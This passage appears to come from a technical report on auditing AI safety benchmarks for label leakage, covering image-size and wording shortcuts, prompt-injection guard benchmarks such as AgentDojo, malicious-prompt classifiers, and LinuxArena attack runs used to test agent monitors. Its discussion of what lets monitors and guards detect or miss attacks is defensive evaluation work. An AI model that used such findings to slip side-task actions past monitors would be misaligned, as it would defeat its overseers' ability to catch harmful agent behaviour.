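The next step is to fit a predictor that uses only these flags. Both teams used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. The predictor should be deliberately weak. One that only counts words and negations has no information about whether swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach, so any success must come from the flags. A language model given the same answers might also use factual knowledge, which would make its success harder to interpret.

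The auditor then scores the predictor out of fold, usually by dividing the items into five parts, fitting on four, scoring the fifth, and repeating until each part has been scored. Related items have to stay in the same part, or the predictor can label test items by memorizing related ones in the training data. In the fake-news corpus that Verma audited, a random split left 19.4% of the test articles with an exact copy in the training data. Barrios and Barrios kept together all cases linked by a shared photograph or pair, which put the 1,200 cases of MSSBench chat into 278 groups.

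The resulting score means little until the auditor compares it with three others, the first of which is the score expected by chance. Namjoo and colleagues estimated this for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, by randomly swapping the labels within each pair of answers and rerunning the test 10,000 times. The AUROC averaged 0.497, and no run reached the 0.715 obtained with the real labels. This comparison shows whether a leak exists but not whether it is large. On VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset with 54,012 claims in the audit, the six features reach only 0.550, yet that result is just as clearly above chance. On RTE, an inference dataset with 277 items, they score 0.500, but the 95% interval runs from 0.435 to 0.571, so the test could have missed a leak as large as VitaminC's.

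The second comparison is with a predictor that always gives the same answer. When Barrios and Barrios merged MOSSBench with SIUO, the best rule based on image size labelled 58.2% of the cases correctly, compared with 57.8% for answering "unsafe" every time. On the science questions of OpenBookQA, the six text features reach 75.0% accuracy, the same as calling every option wrong, because one option in four is right. Their AUROC is 0.542.

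The third comparison is between the predictor and the systems the benchmark is meant to test, on the same items and with the same metric. It is often the most revealing, because a weak predictor may beat a constant answer only modestly and still match the best published scores.

### A size rule against seven commercial models

Barrios and Barrios propose that builders publish these results in a Benchmark Card with seven fields. Two cover what a reader can recover from the image file or the text of the request without seeing the scene. A third states whether the source, the partition of items or some property of the files fixes the label. The next two record how much scores vary between situations regardless of the label, and how often models rank a pair correctly but label it wrongly. The last two record how well a threshold chosen without labels still works when unsafe items become rare,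 and whether a controlled subset exists. These quantities are not new, but the card is meant to standardize which ones builders report and how they measure them.

Filling in the card for six situational safety benchmarks revealed one clear case of leakage through image files. On MSSBench chat, the rule "longest side above 640 pixels means unsafe" labels 988 of 1,200 cases correctly, or 82.3%. Barrios and Barrios gave the same cases to seven commercial models and asked each for a one-word label.

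| System | Accuracy | On safe scenes | On unsafe scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.4% | 94.3% | 82.5% |
| Image-size rule | 82.3% | 93.0% | 71.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 81.8% | 84.3% | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 79.2% | 82.5% | 75.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.8% | 96.5% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 78.3% | 92.5% | 64.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.2% | 84.8% | 63.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 65.8% | 81.8% | 49.7% |

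Only Claude Opus 5.5 beats the rule. Muse Spark and DeepSeek are statistically tied with the rule, and the other four models do significantly worse. The models ran at low reasoning effort with one attempt per case, so these scores don't reflect their best performance. Invalid replies counted as errors, including 41 from DeepSeek. More effort might lift several models above 82.3%, but the rule would still reach that score without using any information about the scene.

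Trying many cut-offs and reporting the luckiest could overstate the accuracy, so the auditors split the groups in half 200 times, chose the best cut-off on one half and scored it on the other. The best cut-off was 640 pixels in 197 of the splits, and the average accuracy on the other half was again 82.3%. The cue arose because the safe and unsafe photographs came from different sources.

The cue also remains after the file is decoded, because a predictor using only the dimensions of the decoded picture labels 79.7% of cases correctly. A predictor using only tiny thumbnails labels just 54 to 56% correctly, so a crude impression of the scene is not enough to match that accuracy.

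An accuracy of about 80% on this benchmark is not by itself evidence that a model recognises danger, because a rule based only on image size reaches it too. The comparison doesn't show that any model uses image size, and a model that scores 81.8% may still be recognising danger in every case it gets right. Barrios and Barrios have released a smaller set of pairs on which the size rule does no better than chance.

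### When the request gives the answer away

Image files reveal little about the label on the other five benchmarks, but the request text often reveals a good deal. To measure this, Barrios and Barrios removed the image and had 14 open models rate the request alone. The table shows the best size rule, the accuracy of always giving the more common label, the AUROC of a predictor using all seven file properties, and the best and median AUROC of the models given only the request.

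| Benchmark | Best size rule | Constant answer | File properties | Request alone: best (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSSBench chat | 82.3% | 50.0% | 0.879 | 0.500 (0.500) |
| MSSBench embodied | 51.3% | 50.0% | 0.484 | 0.718 (0.645) |
| VSCBench | 51.3% | 50.0% | 53.2% accuracy | 0.500 (0.500) |
| ASIMOV | 52.8% | 50.9% | 0.477 | 0.758 (0.650) |
| MOSSBench with SIUO | 58.2% | 57.8% | 0.601 | 0.760 (0.706) |
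| HoliSafe | 56.1% | 51.3% | 0.578 | 0.914 (0.831) |

The part of HoliSafe that Barrios and Barrios audited contains 1,400 cases in which the image and the request are each harmless, but in 718 of them the combination is unsafe. Most of the images appear with both a safe and an unsafe request, so a system should have to work out what the request means in that scene. Yet Molmo2-O-7B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, reaches an AUROC of 0.914 from the text alone and 0.874 when it also sees the image. Six other models also rank the cases better without the image than with it.

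Unlike the size rule, this baseline uses a capable language model, which may be making a real safety judgement about the request, for instance that an activity is risky in most places where people do it. In that case, HoliSafe still measures something related to safety, but its scores don't show that a model can judge a request against what is in the picture. Barrios and Barrios conclude that HoliSafe scores are not evidence of visual situational reasoning.

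An average score can hide the same problem in the embodied part of MSSBench, where a household robot receives instructions in a simulator. In 230 of the 380 pairs, the safe and unsafe scenes come with differently worded instructions, and the best model reaches 0.872 from the wording alone. In the other 150 pairs the wording is identical, so only the scene can separate safe from unsafe, and no model given the image scores above 0.598. The two groups contain different scenes, which may also differ in difficulty. But a single score over all 380 pairs would mostly reflect how well models use the wording, and would give little sign that they barely use the scene.

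The image files show no meaningful cue on three of the six benchmarks: ASIMOV, VSCBench and the embodied part of MSSBench. ASIMOV pairs each of its 59 photographs with both a safe and an unsafe request, so no property of a photograph can predict the label, but prediction from the request alone still scores 0.758. VSCBench is the only benchmark where neither the requests nor the image files showed a meaningful cue. It pairs each request with three safe and three unsafe images, so the wording cannot predict the label, and the file properties predict only 53.2% of the labels.

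### Truthfulness benchmarks and the word "no"

TruthfulQA has a longer history of this problem. Its original multiple-choice form offered one correct answer among several wrong ones. Namjoo and colleagues recount that Turner and Kurzeja showed in 2025 that test-taking tricks worked on it, such as picking the odd one out or eliminating paraphrases. If two options mean the same thing and only one option can be right, both must be wrong. A small classifier using such heuristics came close to the best published results without ever seeing the question.

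A new version of the benchmark, released in response and now the recommended default, pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, so there is no odd one out and no pair of paraphrases to eliminate. This removed the flags that came from having several options, but not those in the wording of individual answers.

Namjoo and colleagues applied their six features to the 790 pairs in the new version. In the original data, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. A rule that labels an answer true only if it opens with a negation would be right on 25% of true answers and 94% of false ones, or 59.5% overall. Combining all six features raises the accuracy to 68.9%, without using the question or any knowledge of the facts.

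Most of this comes from a few ordinary words. "Nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones, while "no" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones. When Namjoo and colleagues dropped the feature for opening with a negation, the accuracy did not change, because the number of negation words carries much of the same information. Dropping both features reduced the AUROC from 0.715 to 0.592. An auditor who removes correlated flags one at a time can therefore wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

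The predictor scored 68.9%, higher than the best score of 66.9% on one public TruthfulQA leaderboard in May 2026. Namjoo and colleagues point out that the two figures measure different things, since the leaderboard scores models that answer the questions. The comparison also favors the predictor, because current models approach human performance on the new version. Comparing the predictor with chance gives more reliable evidence of a leak.

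HaluEval QA, which pairs accurate answers with hallucinated ones, leaks its labels far more. The same six features reach an AUROC of 0.973 and an accuracy of 94.4% because hallucinated answers are longer, averaging 11.2 words compared with 2.3 for accurate ones. Without the features for length and regularity, the AUROC is 0.544. A system that called every long answer a hallucination would score very well on these items but would mislabel accurate answers written in full sentences.

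Other researchers had already documented this artifact, but a known artifact can spread to new benchmarks when builders reuse items. HaluBench, a later benchmark for hallucination detectors, takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA with their original labels, so a builder who audits only newly written items would miss two-thirds of it. The six features reach 0.971 on the reused examples, although a detector is supposed to compare each answer with the source text.

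MedHallu, which pairs conclusions from medical research with hallucinated answers written by a model, has a less obvious leak. Length alone reaches 0.710, and all six features together reach 0.821, so shortening the hallucinated answers would probably remove only part of the leak. The features do much worse on the other datasets in the audit, from 0.641 on the inference dataset MultiNLI down to 0.500 on RTE. These differences do not rank the benchmarks by overall quality, because Namjoo and colleagues designed the features with TruthfulQA in mind, and a dataset worded differently could leak through features they did not measure.

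### Tags, verbs and command length in agent benchmarks

In agent benchmarks, a flag can be a short piece of text that the benchmark's software inserts. A rule that blocks every AgentDojo step with INFORMATION tags catches all 352 unsafe steps. It also blocks 321 of the 868 safe steps, a false-positive rate of 37.0%, and its F1 is 0.687.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger then added a second condition. Their new rule blocks a step only if the tags are present and the name of the current tool begins with one of 11 verbs that suggest a side effect, such as "send", "delete" or "update". This raises the F1 to 0.802 and the balanced accuracy to 89.4%. The published rates imply that the rule blocks 342 of the 352 unsafe steps and 159 safe ones, half as many safe steps as the tags alone would block. They settled on the verb list after a first look at the data, so the rule may do well partly because the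 list suits these particular steps.

TS-Guard and Claude Haiku 4.5 both raise fewer false alarms than a rule that blocks every tagged step. The block rates that Demirkiran and Ernstberger report for tagged and untagged steps imply that TS-Guard blocks about 7% of all safe steps and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 28%, while the rule would block 37.0%. These rates don't show which guard is better overall, because they leave out how many unsafe steps each one catches.

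A third flag comes from LinuxArena, which tests ways of overseeing agents in live software environments. Its public sample includes both honest runs and runs with an attack. Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed duplicates and kept 576 runs with shell commands, 176 of them attacks. Attack runs have shorter commands, and average command length alone separates them from honest runs with an AUROC of 0.910. A classifier that reads the text of the commands reaches 0.934, so the text adds little beyond length.

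One likely reason is that different authors produced the two classes. In a subset with scores from a Claude Opus 4.6 monitor, people wrote the 70 attacks, and a Claude Opus model generated the 200 honest runs. The number of actions in a run predicts the label even better than command length there, with an AUROC of 0.947 against 0.905. To test whether the monitor added anything beyond command length, Demirkiran and Ernstberger sorted the runs into four bands by command length and compared runs within each band. The monitor's AUROC was 0.896, while the AUROC for command length fell to 0.607. This makes it unlikely that the monitor was only responding to short commands. The number of actions could still explain some of its success, because the bands do not hold it constant.

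### How a constant answer can look competent

AgentHarm-Traj shows why the choice of metric can matter more than the choice of flag. Its simplest baseline needs no flag at all: calling every step unsafe gets an F1 of 0.836. For any dataset, a rule that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of unsafe items, p. Its F1 is therefore

F1 of always answering "unsafe" = 2p / (1 + p)

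This gives 0.667 when half the items are unsafe and 0.947 when nine in ten are. Balanced accuracy is 0.500 in both cases.

TS-Guard does separate safe steps from unsafe ones on AgentHarm-Traj, but its lead over the constant answer looks much smaller in F1 than in balanced accuracy. Its F1 is 0.902, only 0.066 above the constant answer's 0.836, while its balanced accuracy is 0.754, which is 0.254 above. The F1 alone can make the guard look nearly perfect, and comparing it with the baseline can make the guard look nearly worthless, but both impressions are wrong.

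The same formula explains why F1 scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare. A constant answer scores 0.448 on the AgentDojo steps, where 29% are unsafe. The tags score well above that, at 0.687, but on AgentHarm-Traj a score of 0.687 would be below the constant answer's. A reported F1 should be accompanied by the constant answer's F1, or at least by the share of unsafe items, so that readers can calculate it.

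### Predictable labels that are legitimate

A successful baseline shows that a flag helps predict the label in this dataset, but not that the flag is spurious. Demirkiran and Ernstberger call a strong result "a trigger, not a verdict". The INFORMATION tags, for example, mark text from an untrusted source. Hiding that source to defeat the baseline would make the task less realistic and remove evidence that a guard ought to use.

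The link between negation and correct answers in TruthfulQA is partly defensible too. The questions concern misconceptions, and the correct answer to what happens if someone breaks a superstition is often that nothing happens. Namjoo and colleagues accept this, but argue that in a general measure of truthfulness, wording should not reveal so much about which answer is correct. Their objection is stronger for broader claims. Some link between truth and negation is acceptable if the claim is only that a model resists popular myths, since the link also exists outside the benchmark. But showing that a model can tell truth from falsehood requires items on which "no" is as likely to be wrong as right.

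One way to sort these cases is to ask whether a careful human judge who cared only about the construct would want the information. The judge would want to know an instruction's source but not a photograph's width. The HoliSafe request falls in between because it is relevant to danger but not sufficient for the benchmark's claim.

Even a legitimate flag limits what a score can show. The tags alone catch every unsafe AgentDojo step, so a guard with perfect recall on this dataset may have learned only to detect the tags. One remedy is to score the 673 tagged steps separately, since the tag cannot distinguish safe steps from unsafe ones when all of them have it. The list of verbs still helps predict the label on these steps. It catches 342 of the 352 unsafe ones and blocks 159 of the 321 safe ones, for a balanced accuracy of 73.8%. A guard would have to beat that figure before its score on tagged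 steps suggested that it uses more than the tool's name.

### Leaks that a baseline misses

The opposite inference is weaker still. Namjoo and colleagues cite a warning by Feng and colleagues (2019) that a partial-input baseline can miss artifacts that appear only when the whole input is available. For example, an invented benchmark might have 400 items, with 100 for each combination of two request templates, A and B, and two photograph sources, 1 and 2. The label is unsafe when A is combined with 1 or B with 2, and safe otherwise.

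| Constructed example | Source 1 | Source 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Template A | 100 unsafe | 100 safe |
| Template B | 100 safe | 100 unsafe |

Half of the items from each template and half from each source are unsafe, so a baseline given only the template or only the source scores 50%. A logistic regression given both does no better, because it can only add their separate effects, which are both zero. But a system that memorised the four combinations of template and source would score 100% without recognising any danger. To catch this leak, an auditor has to test combinations of flags, for example with a lookup table or a small decision tree.

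A baseline can also test the wrong part of the item. On MSSBench chat, all 14 models score exactly 0.500 when given only the request, because both scenes in a pair share the same request. An auditor who ran only that test would conclude that the benchmark has no shortcut and miss a size rule that predicts the label correctly 82.3% of the time.

The overall score can hide a leak in part of a dataset. On HoliSafe as a whole, file properties predict the label with an AUROC of only 0.578. The AUROC is 0.503 for images that appear with both labels, because the same file is safe in one case and unsafe in another, but 0.866 for the 263 cases whose image carries only one label. The gap is smaller in the merger of MOSSBench and SIUO, where the AUROC is 0.601 overall and 0.723 among groups in which every case has the same label. An auditor should therefore report results separately for items that share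 an image, request or template across both labels and for items that do not.

Finally, the predictor may be too weak to detect leakage. On SNLI, the six text features reach an AUROC of only 0.591, although work in 2018 using models that read the whole hypothesis had already found heavy leakage in the dataset. On TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues report that Chandak and colleagues trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, to choose between answers without seeing the question, and that it reached 83%, compared with 68.9% for the six features. The extra 14 points could come from subtler wording patterns or from the model's factual knowledge, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

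Running both a weak and a strong predictor narrows the possible explanations. If the weak one succeeds, the cause is easy to identify. If the strong one fails, many possible leaks become less likely, whereas a failure by the weak one is much weaker evidence. Namjoo and colleagues accordingly treat the 0.528 that remains in their pruned version of TruthfulQA as a limit on the leakage that these six features can express, not as proof that the answers are free of leaks. A builder who reports finding no leak should also publish the list of flags, the type of predictor and the confidence interval, so that readers can see which leaks the test could have detected and how large they would have had to be.

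## Testing whether the score survives new sources and a change in the unit counted

A partial-input baseline shows that a flag predicts the labels of one benchmark, but people who rely on a guard's score want to know how the guard will handle tools, users and attacks that the benchmark does not contain. An auditor can get closer to an answer with a group holdout, fitting a predictor on data that excludes a whole source, domain or template and then testing it on the excluded data.

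A random split can't replace a test on new sources, because it assigns items one at a time. If 50 items come from one email template, an 80/20 split puts about 40 in the training data and 10 in the test data. If every item from that template is unsafe, a predictor that has memorised the template gets all 10 right, just as one that recognises the danger would.

### Removing duplicates and choosing the groups

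The auditor first removes duplicates, which are safer to find by content than by identifier. LinuxArena's public sample has 918 rows with shell commands, but many repeat the same actions with a response from a different monitoring run. Demirkiran and Ernstberger ignored the rows' supposedly unique identifier. They deleted the monitor's response from each row, computed a hash (a short fingerprint) of the remaining actions, and kept one row per hash, which left 576 rows.

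Deleting rows that repeat an identifier can also skew a dataset. In AgentHarm-Traj, an interaction is one task with all the steps the agent took on it. Repeated segment identifiers appear in 57 of the 72 harmful interactions and in none of the 125 benign ones, so deleting every repeat would remove steps only from harmful tasks.

The choice of groups depends on the suspected flag, which must not appear on both sides of the split. On LinuxArena, Demirkiran and Ernstberger trained a classifier on the commands from nine environments and tested it on the tenth. Across the ten held-out environments, its AUROC ranged from 0.900 to 1.000. These scores don't rule out a collection artifact, because holding out one environment wouldn't remove a trace that the collection of attack runs had left in every environment. Differences between agents do not seem to fully explain the scores, since the classifier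 still reached 0.955 on runs from a single model, Claude Haiku. Testing for a collection artifact would require attack and honest runs from a different collection effort.

Once the groups are fixed, the auditor holds out each one in turn. The report should give each group's size and score as well as the mean.

### Tool names in AgentDojo

The AgentDojo steps come from four domains, including banking. Demirkiran and Ernstberger built a lookup table that stores the more common label for each tool name and ignores everything else about a step. For a tool that isn't in the table, it returns "safe", the more common label in the training data. Nobody could deploy the table as a guard, since it is built from the benchmark's own labels, but it measures how well tool names alone predict those labels.

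When all four domains were mixed across five folds, the lookup reached an F1 of 0.901 and a balanced accuracy of 92.5%. Its F1 fell to 0.495 on a domain left out of training. The mixed folds already kept all the steps of an interaction together, but that precaution did not reveal this drop.

The high score was possible because the 40 tool names that occur with only one label cover 776 of the 1,220 steps. The low score resulted from the small overlap between domains, since only 211 steps (17.3%) use a tool that also appears in another domain. The table separates these steps from the rest.

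| Steps in held-out domains | Unsafe, caught | Unsafe, missed | Safe, passed | Safe, blocked | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool seen in training (211) | 137 | 6 | 4 | 64 | 0.797 | 50.8% |
| Tool not seen (1,009) | 0 | 209 | 800 | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| All (1,220) | 137 | 215 | 804 | 64 | 0.495 | 65.8% |

The lookup calls 201 of the 211 steps with a familiar tool unsafe, and its F1 of 0.797 on those steps is slightly below the 0.808 it would get by calling them all unsafe. It performs at or near chance on both familiar and unfamiliar tools, so almost nothing it learned about individual tools carries over to a new domain. Its overall balanced accuracy reaches 65.8% only because tools found in several domains happen to be used in riskier steps. Of the steps with a familiar tool, 67.8% are unsafe, compared with 20.7% of the others.

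A guard tuned on a random share of these steps and tested on the rest could therefore score around 0.9 by learning tool names. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) instead trained TS-Guard on steps from two other collections of agent runs, AgentAlign and three of the ten domains of ASB, and kept AgentDojo and AgentHarm for testing. Its F1 of 0.862 on the AgentDojo steps can't come from labels memorised in training.

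### Malicious prompts from 18 datasets

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied group holdouts to classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as jailbreaks and instructions hidden in emails. The benchmark contains about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, and 47% of the prompts are malicious. The main classifier is a logistic regression on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads a prompt.

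With random folds, this classifier reached an AUROC of 0.996, but this fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out a whole dataset at a time. The classifier reached 0.997 on the official test sets that six of the datasets provide, so an official split does not prevent inflated scores when both halves come from the same source. Classifiers built on three other models also scored above 0.99 with random folds and fell to between 0.829 and 0.920 with whole datasets held out.

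One likely reason is that a prompt's source often determines its label. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so any prompt in those eleven could be labelled by recognising its dataset. The datasets were easy to recognise, since a separate classifier identified the correct one for 96.6% of prompts, compared with 5.6% expected from guessing. But single-label datasets don't fully explain the drop, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both labels.

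Accuracy on held-out datasets averages 80.6%, but it ranges from 99.6% on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, to 42.8% on HarmBench. Every HarmBench prompt is malicious, so the classifier missed 57% of them. The results also depend on the underlying model. The classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, while the one built on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

The AUROC of 0.912 needs careful interpretation because it pools scores from classifiers that Fomin fitted separately. The best cut-off ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, so a benign prompt from one dataset can score higher than a malicious prompt from another even if the classifier ranks prompts well within each dataset. This is a problem for a guard with one fixed cut-off, but the remedy is recalibration rather than the better classifier that poor ranking would require.

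Duplicates may have made the holdout too easy. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts had exact copies in another dataset, all of them benign. Holding out one dataset leaves these copies in the training data. Fomin expects that removing them would widen the gap, if anything.

Fomin is cautious about what causes the drop. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset lowered accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, compared with 0.02 points for random directions. The information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, but Fomin describes this as "not proof of causal entanglement". Deleting 14 features whose usefulness depended on particular datasets changed the average AUROC by only 0.1 points, so Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. There is strong evidence that random splits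 overstate performance on new datasets, but much weaker evidence about what the classifiers rely on.

### A harder domain or a failure to transfer

A low score on a held-out domain may only mean that its items are hard. To check, the auditor keeps the test items fixed and changes the training data. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models on new hospitals, countries or users, uses this comparison where the data allow it. In one task, models find heads of wheat in photographs, with training images from Europe and test images from North America. Dense fields are harder for any model, so a drop between continents proves little. *WILDS* therefore also reports results for a second model, trained on a mixture that included some North American images. It scored 63.3% on the North American test, compared with 49.6% for the model trained without them. Both models were tested on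 the same photographs, so harder photographs can't explain the 13.7-point difference.

The same comparison can rule out a shift as the cause of a performance gap. *WILDS* also examines police stops in New York, using a model to predict whether pedestrians stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. The model's performance varied widely by race and location. Training models specifically on the groups with the worst results did not reduce the differences, so the paper concludes that the shift between groups was not the cause. It suggests that the data may be noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing.

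The AgentDojo lookup passes this check, since the scores of 0.901 and 0.495 cover the same 1,220 steps and only the training data differ. For individual datasets, Fomin's results allow a rougher comparison:

| Dataset | Accuracy with the source in training | Accuracy with the source held out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
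| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The classifier scores almost the same on Qualifire and Deepset when each is held out of training. Its Qualifire score is 18 points higher when Qualifire is in the training data, so most of its held-out errors there come from a failure to transfer. Deepset is hard even for a classifier trained on it. However, the held-out and in-training scores come from different samples, and Deepset's official test set has only 116 prompts.

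When nobody can retrain the guard, other guards' scores can give some idea of how hard each source is. TS-Guard trained on part of ASB, and its F1 on the remaining ASB domains is 0.948. The seven other systems that Mou and colleagues tested scored between 0.136 and 0.630 there, below the 0.653 that a guard would get by calling every step unsafe. On AgentHarm-Traj, which TS-Guard had not trained on, its lead over the best of the seven shrinks from 32 points to 4. Training on ASB may explain much of this difference, but TS-Guard may also have a useful skill that Mou and colleagues note most guards lack, which is inferring from a tool's description that the tool is harmful. Retraining TS-Guard without ASB and testing it on the same domains would show how much its score depends on having trained on that source.

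Even a clear failure to transfer doesn't prove that a system used a shortcut, because a holdout removes information the system could legitimately learn from along with the flags. When Fomin held out whole categories of attack, accuracy on directly harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. This may have happened simply because the classifier's training data contained no such requests labelled malicious. The AgentDojo lookup does rely on a shortcut, since tool names are its only input.

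### Counting steps or counting tasks

Changing only the weights of the items can also change a score. In AgentHarm-Traj, a harmful interaction has on average over four times as many steps as a benign one, so it counts for more when every step has equal weight. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger gave each interaction the same total weight, TS-Guard's F1 fell from 0.902 to 0.719, while its balanced accuracy rose from 75.4% to 77.6%.

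| TS-Guard on AgentHarm-Traj | Steps count equally | Interactions count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe share of the data | 71.8% | 36.5% |
| Recall on unsafe steps | 97% | 97% |
| Safe steps allowed | 54% | 58% |
| Precision | 84% | 57% |
| F1 | 0.902 | 0.719 |
| F1 of always answering "unsafe" | 0.836 | 0.535 |
| Balanced accuracy | 75.4% | 77.6% |

TS-Guard catches almost every unsafe step under either weighting, but it also blocks over 40% of the safe ones. Weighting by interaction roughly halves the unsafe share of the data, so false alarms make up more of the guard's "unsafe" answers, which lowers precision and therefore F1. But the guard's lead over the constant answer grows from 0.066 to 0.184, so the lower F1 does not mean the guard is worse.

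The figures for steps support a claim about how often the guard is right on steps like these, in these proportions, but a claim about tasks needs the figures for interactions. Neither F1 score measures how many ordinary tasks the guard would interrupt, though the weighted figures give a minimum. On average, the guard blocks about 42% of the steps in a benign interaction, so at least about 42% of benign interactions must contain a blocked step.

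Precision and F1 would change again in use, where harmful tasks presumably make up much less than 36.5% of the total. If 1% of tasks were harmful and the guard's error rates under the interaction weighting stayed the same, only about 2% of its "unsafe" answers would be correct. Balanced accuracy would still be 77.6%, so it would not show how many false alarms users would see.

The unit also matters when researchers fix a false-alarm rate. On LinuxArena, the Claude Opus 4.6 monitor catches 42.9% of attacks if it may flag 1% of honest runs, and is expected to catch 78.5% if it may flag 1% of the individual actions in those runs. The second limit is much looser because honest runs average about 62 actions. If false alarms were independent, about 47% of honest runs would contain at least one.

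### Confidence intervals when steps repeat

The usual formula for a confidence interval assumes that every item is a separate piece of evidence. Steps from one task share a request, a history and often a tool, so a guard that misjudges one is likely to misjudge the others. Treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for items from the same group:

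clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here SE is the standard error, n is the number of items, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different items in the same group, and s̄ is the overall mean. The sum covers every such pair, counted in both orders. If scores within a group tend to be above or below the mean together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the sum is close to zero.

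The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, and only 1.10 for the reading test RACE-H. Miller advises publishing the number of groups next to the number of questions.

TS-Guard's 97% recall on AgentHarm-Traj is measured on 525 unsafe steps. If those steps were independent, the 95% interval would be about 1.5 points either side. But they come from 72 interactions. If every interaction had the same number of steps and the guard got either all or none of an interaction's steps right, there would be only 72 independent results, and the interval would widen to about 4 points either side. The true margin probably lies in between, and the formula for the effective number of correlated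 flags gives it once the correlation between steps is known.

The wider interval would extend past 100%, which is impossible for recall. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that intervals based on the normal distribution fail in this way on small benchmarks. They simulated evaluations where they knew the true accuracy and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. With 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Clustered intervals were also unreliable when questions came in groups and data were scarce. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that estimates a separate accuracy for each group, which also extends to metrics such as F1.

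Another option is to resample whole groups with replacement and recalculate the score each time. Demirkiran and Ernstberger did this for command length in LinuxArena, keeping together all runs with the same main task and side task. The AUROC of 0.910 had a 95% interval from 0.873 to 0.941. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, calculates clustered standard errors. *evalci* can also correct for testing many pairs of models at once.

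All of these methods work poorly when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for clustered errors. With 11 to 20 groups, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 8 to 12% of the time. AgentDojo has four domains. Clustering by interaction can show how precise a guard's score is within them, but four are too few to estimate how much the score would vary in a fifth. Reporting a separate score for each domain and limiting claims to those four would serve its users better.

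## Testing whether the system under test relies on the flag

A benchmark can leak its labels even if no tested system exploits the leak. To find out whether a system exploits it, an auditor needs that system's decisions, preferably on items the auditor has altered.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) collected cases from image recognition, language and reinforcement learning, and warned that once a model finds a predictive feature, its decisions may depend entirely on that feature, even if it is an artifact of the dataset. Each system has to be tested for this dependence.

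### Three levels of evidence

Demirkiran and Ernstberger arrange the tests as a ladder. The lowest level, label predictability, covers the baselines and lookup tables of the previous sections, which involve no guard at all. The middle level is association, which compares how often a guard blocks items with and without the flag:

association = P(block | flag present) − P(block | flag absent)

The auditor should calculate this within a set of comparable items, such as all the steps labelled safe. Across the whole AgentDojo dataset, even a guard that made no mistakes would block 52% of the steps with INFORMATION tags and none of the others, because every unsafe step has the tags.

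At the top is sensitivity to paired edits. The auditor changes the flag in an item, leaves everything else alone, and gives the guard both versions. If the guard always gives the same answer to the same input, the natural measure is the flip rate:

flip rate = (1/n) × Σ 1[g(xᵢ) ≠ g(T(xᵢ))]

Here n is the number of items, xᵢ is an original item, T(xᵢ) is its edited version, and g is the guard's decision, 1 for block and 0 for allow. The bracket equals 1 when the two decisions differ and 0 otherwise.

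Guards built on language models often answer the same input differently from one call to the next, and this produces flips that have nothing to do with the edit. A guard that blocks a borderline step half the time will disagree with itself in half of all repeated pairs. For such guards, Demirkiran and Ernstberger use the change in blocking probability:

Δ = (1/n) × Σ (P[g(T(xᵢ)) = 1] − P[g(xᵢ) = 1])

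The auditor estimates each probability from repeated calls. Random disagreements tend to cancel because they go in both directions. Real effects can cancel too. If an edit makes a guard stricter on ten items and more lenient by the same amount on ten others, Δ is zero. A report should therefore also count the items that moved in each direction.

| Level | Comparison | A positive result supports | Still open |
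|---|---|---|---|
| Label predictability | Flag against labels | A system could score well by following the flag | Whether any system does |
| Association | Guard's decisions with and without the flag | The flag is worth testing on this guard | Whether other differences between the items explain the gap |
| Paired edits | Guard's decisions on the same item before and after an edit | The edit changes this guard's decisions | Whether the edit changed something a good guard should notice |

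### An experiment on 64 AgentDojo steps

Demirkiran and Ernstberger first measured the association between the tags and blocking for seven guards, using only the AgentDojo steps labelled safe.

| Guard | Tagged safe steps blocked | Untagged safe steps blocked | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 239 of 321 | 2 of 547 | 74.09 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 36 of 321 | 4 of 547 | 10.48 |
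| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19 of 321 | 2 of 547 | 5.55 |
| GPT-5.5 | 17 of 320 | 6 of 547 | 4.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13 of 321 | 0 of 547 | 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12 of 321 | 0 of 547 | 3.74 |
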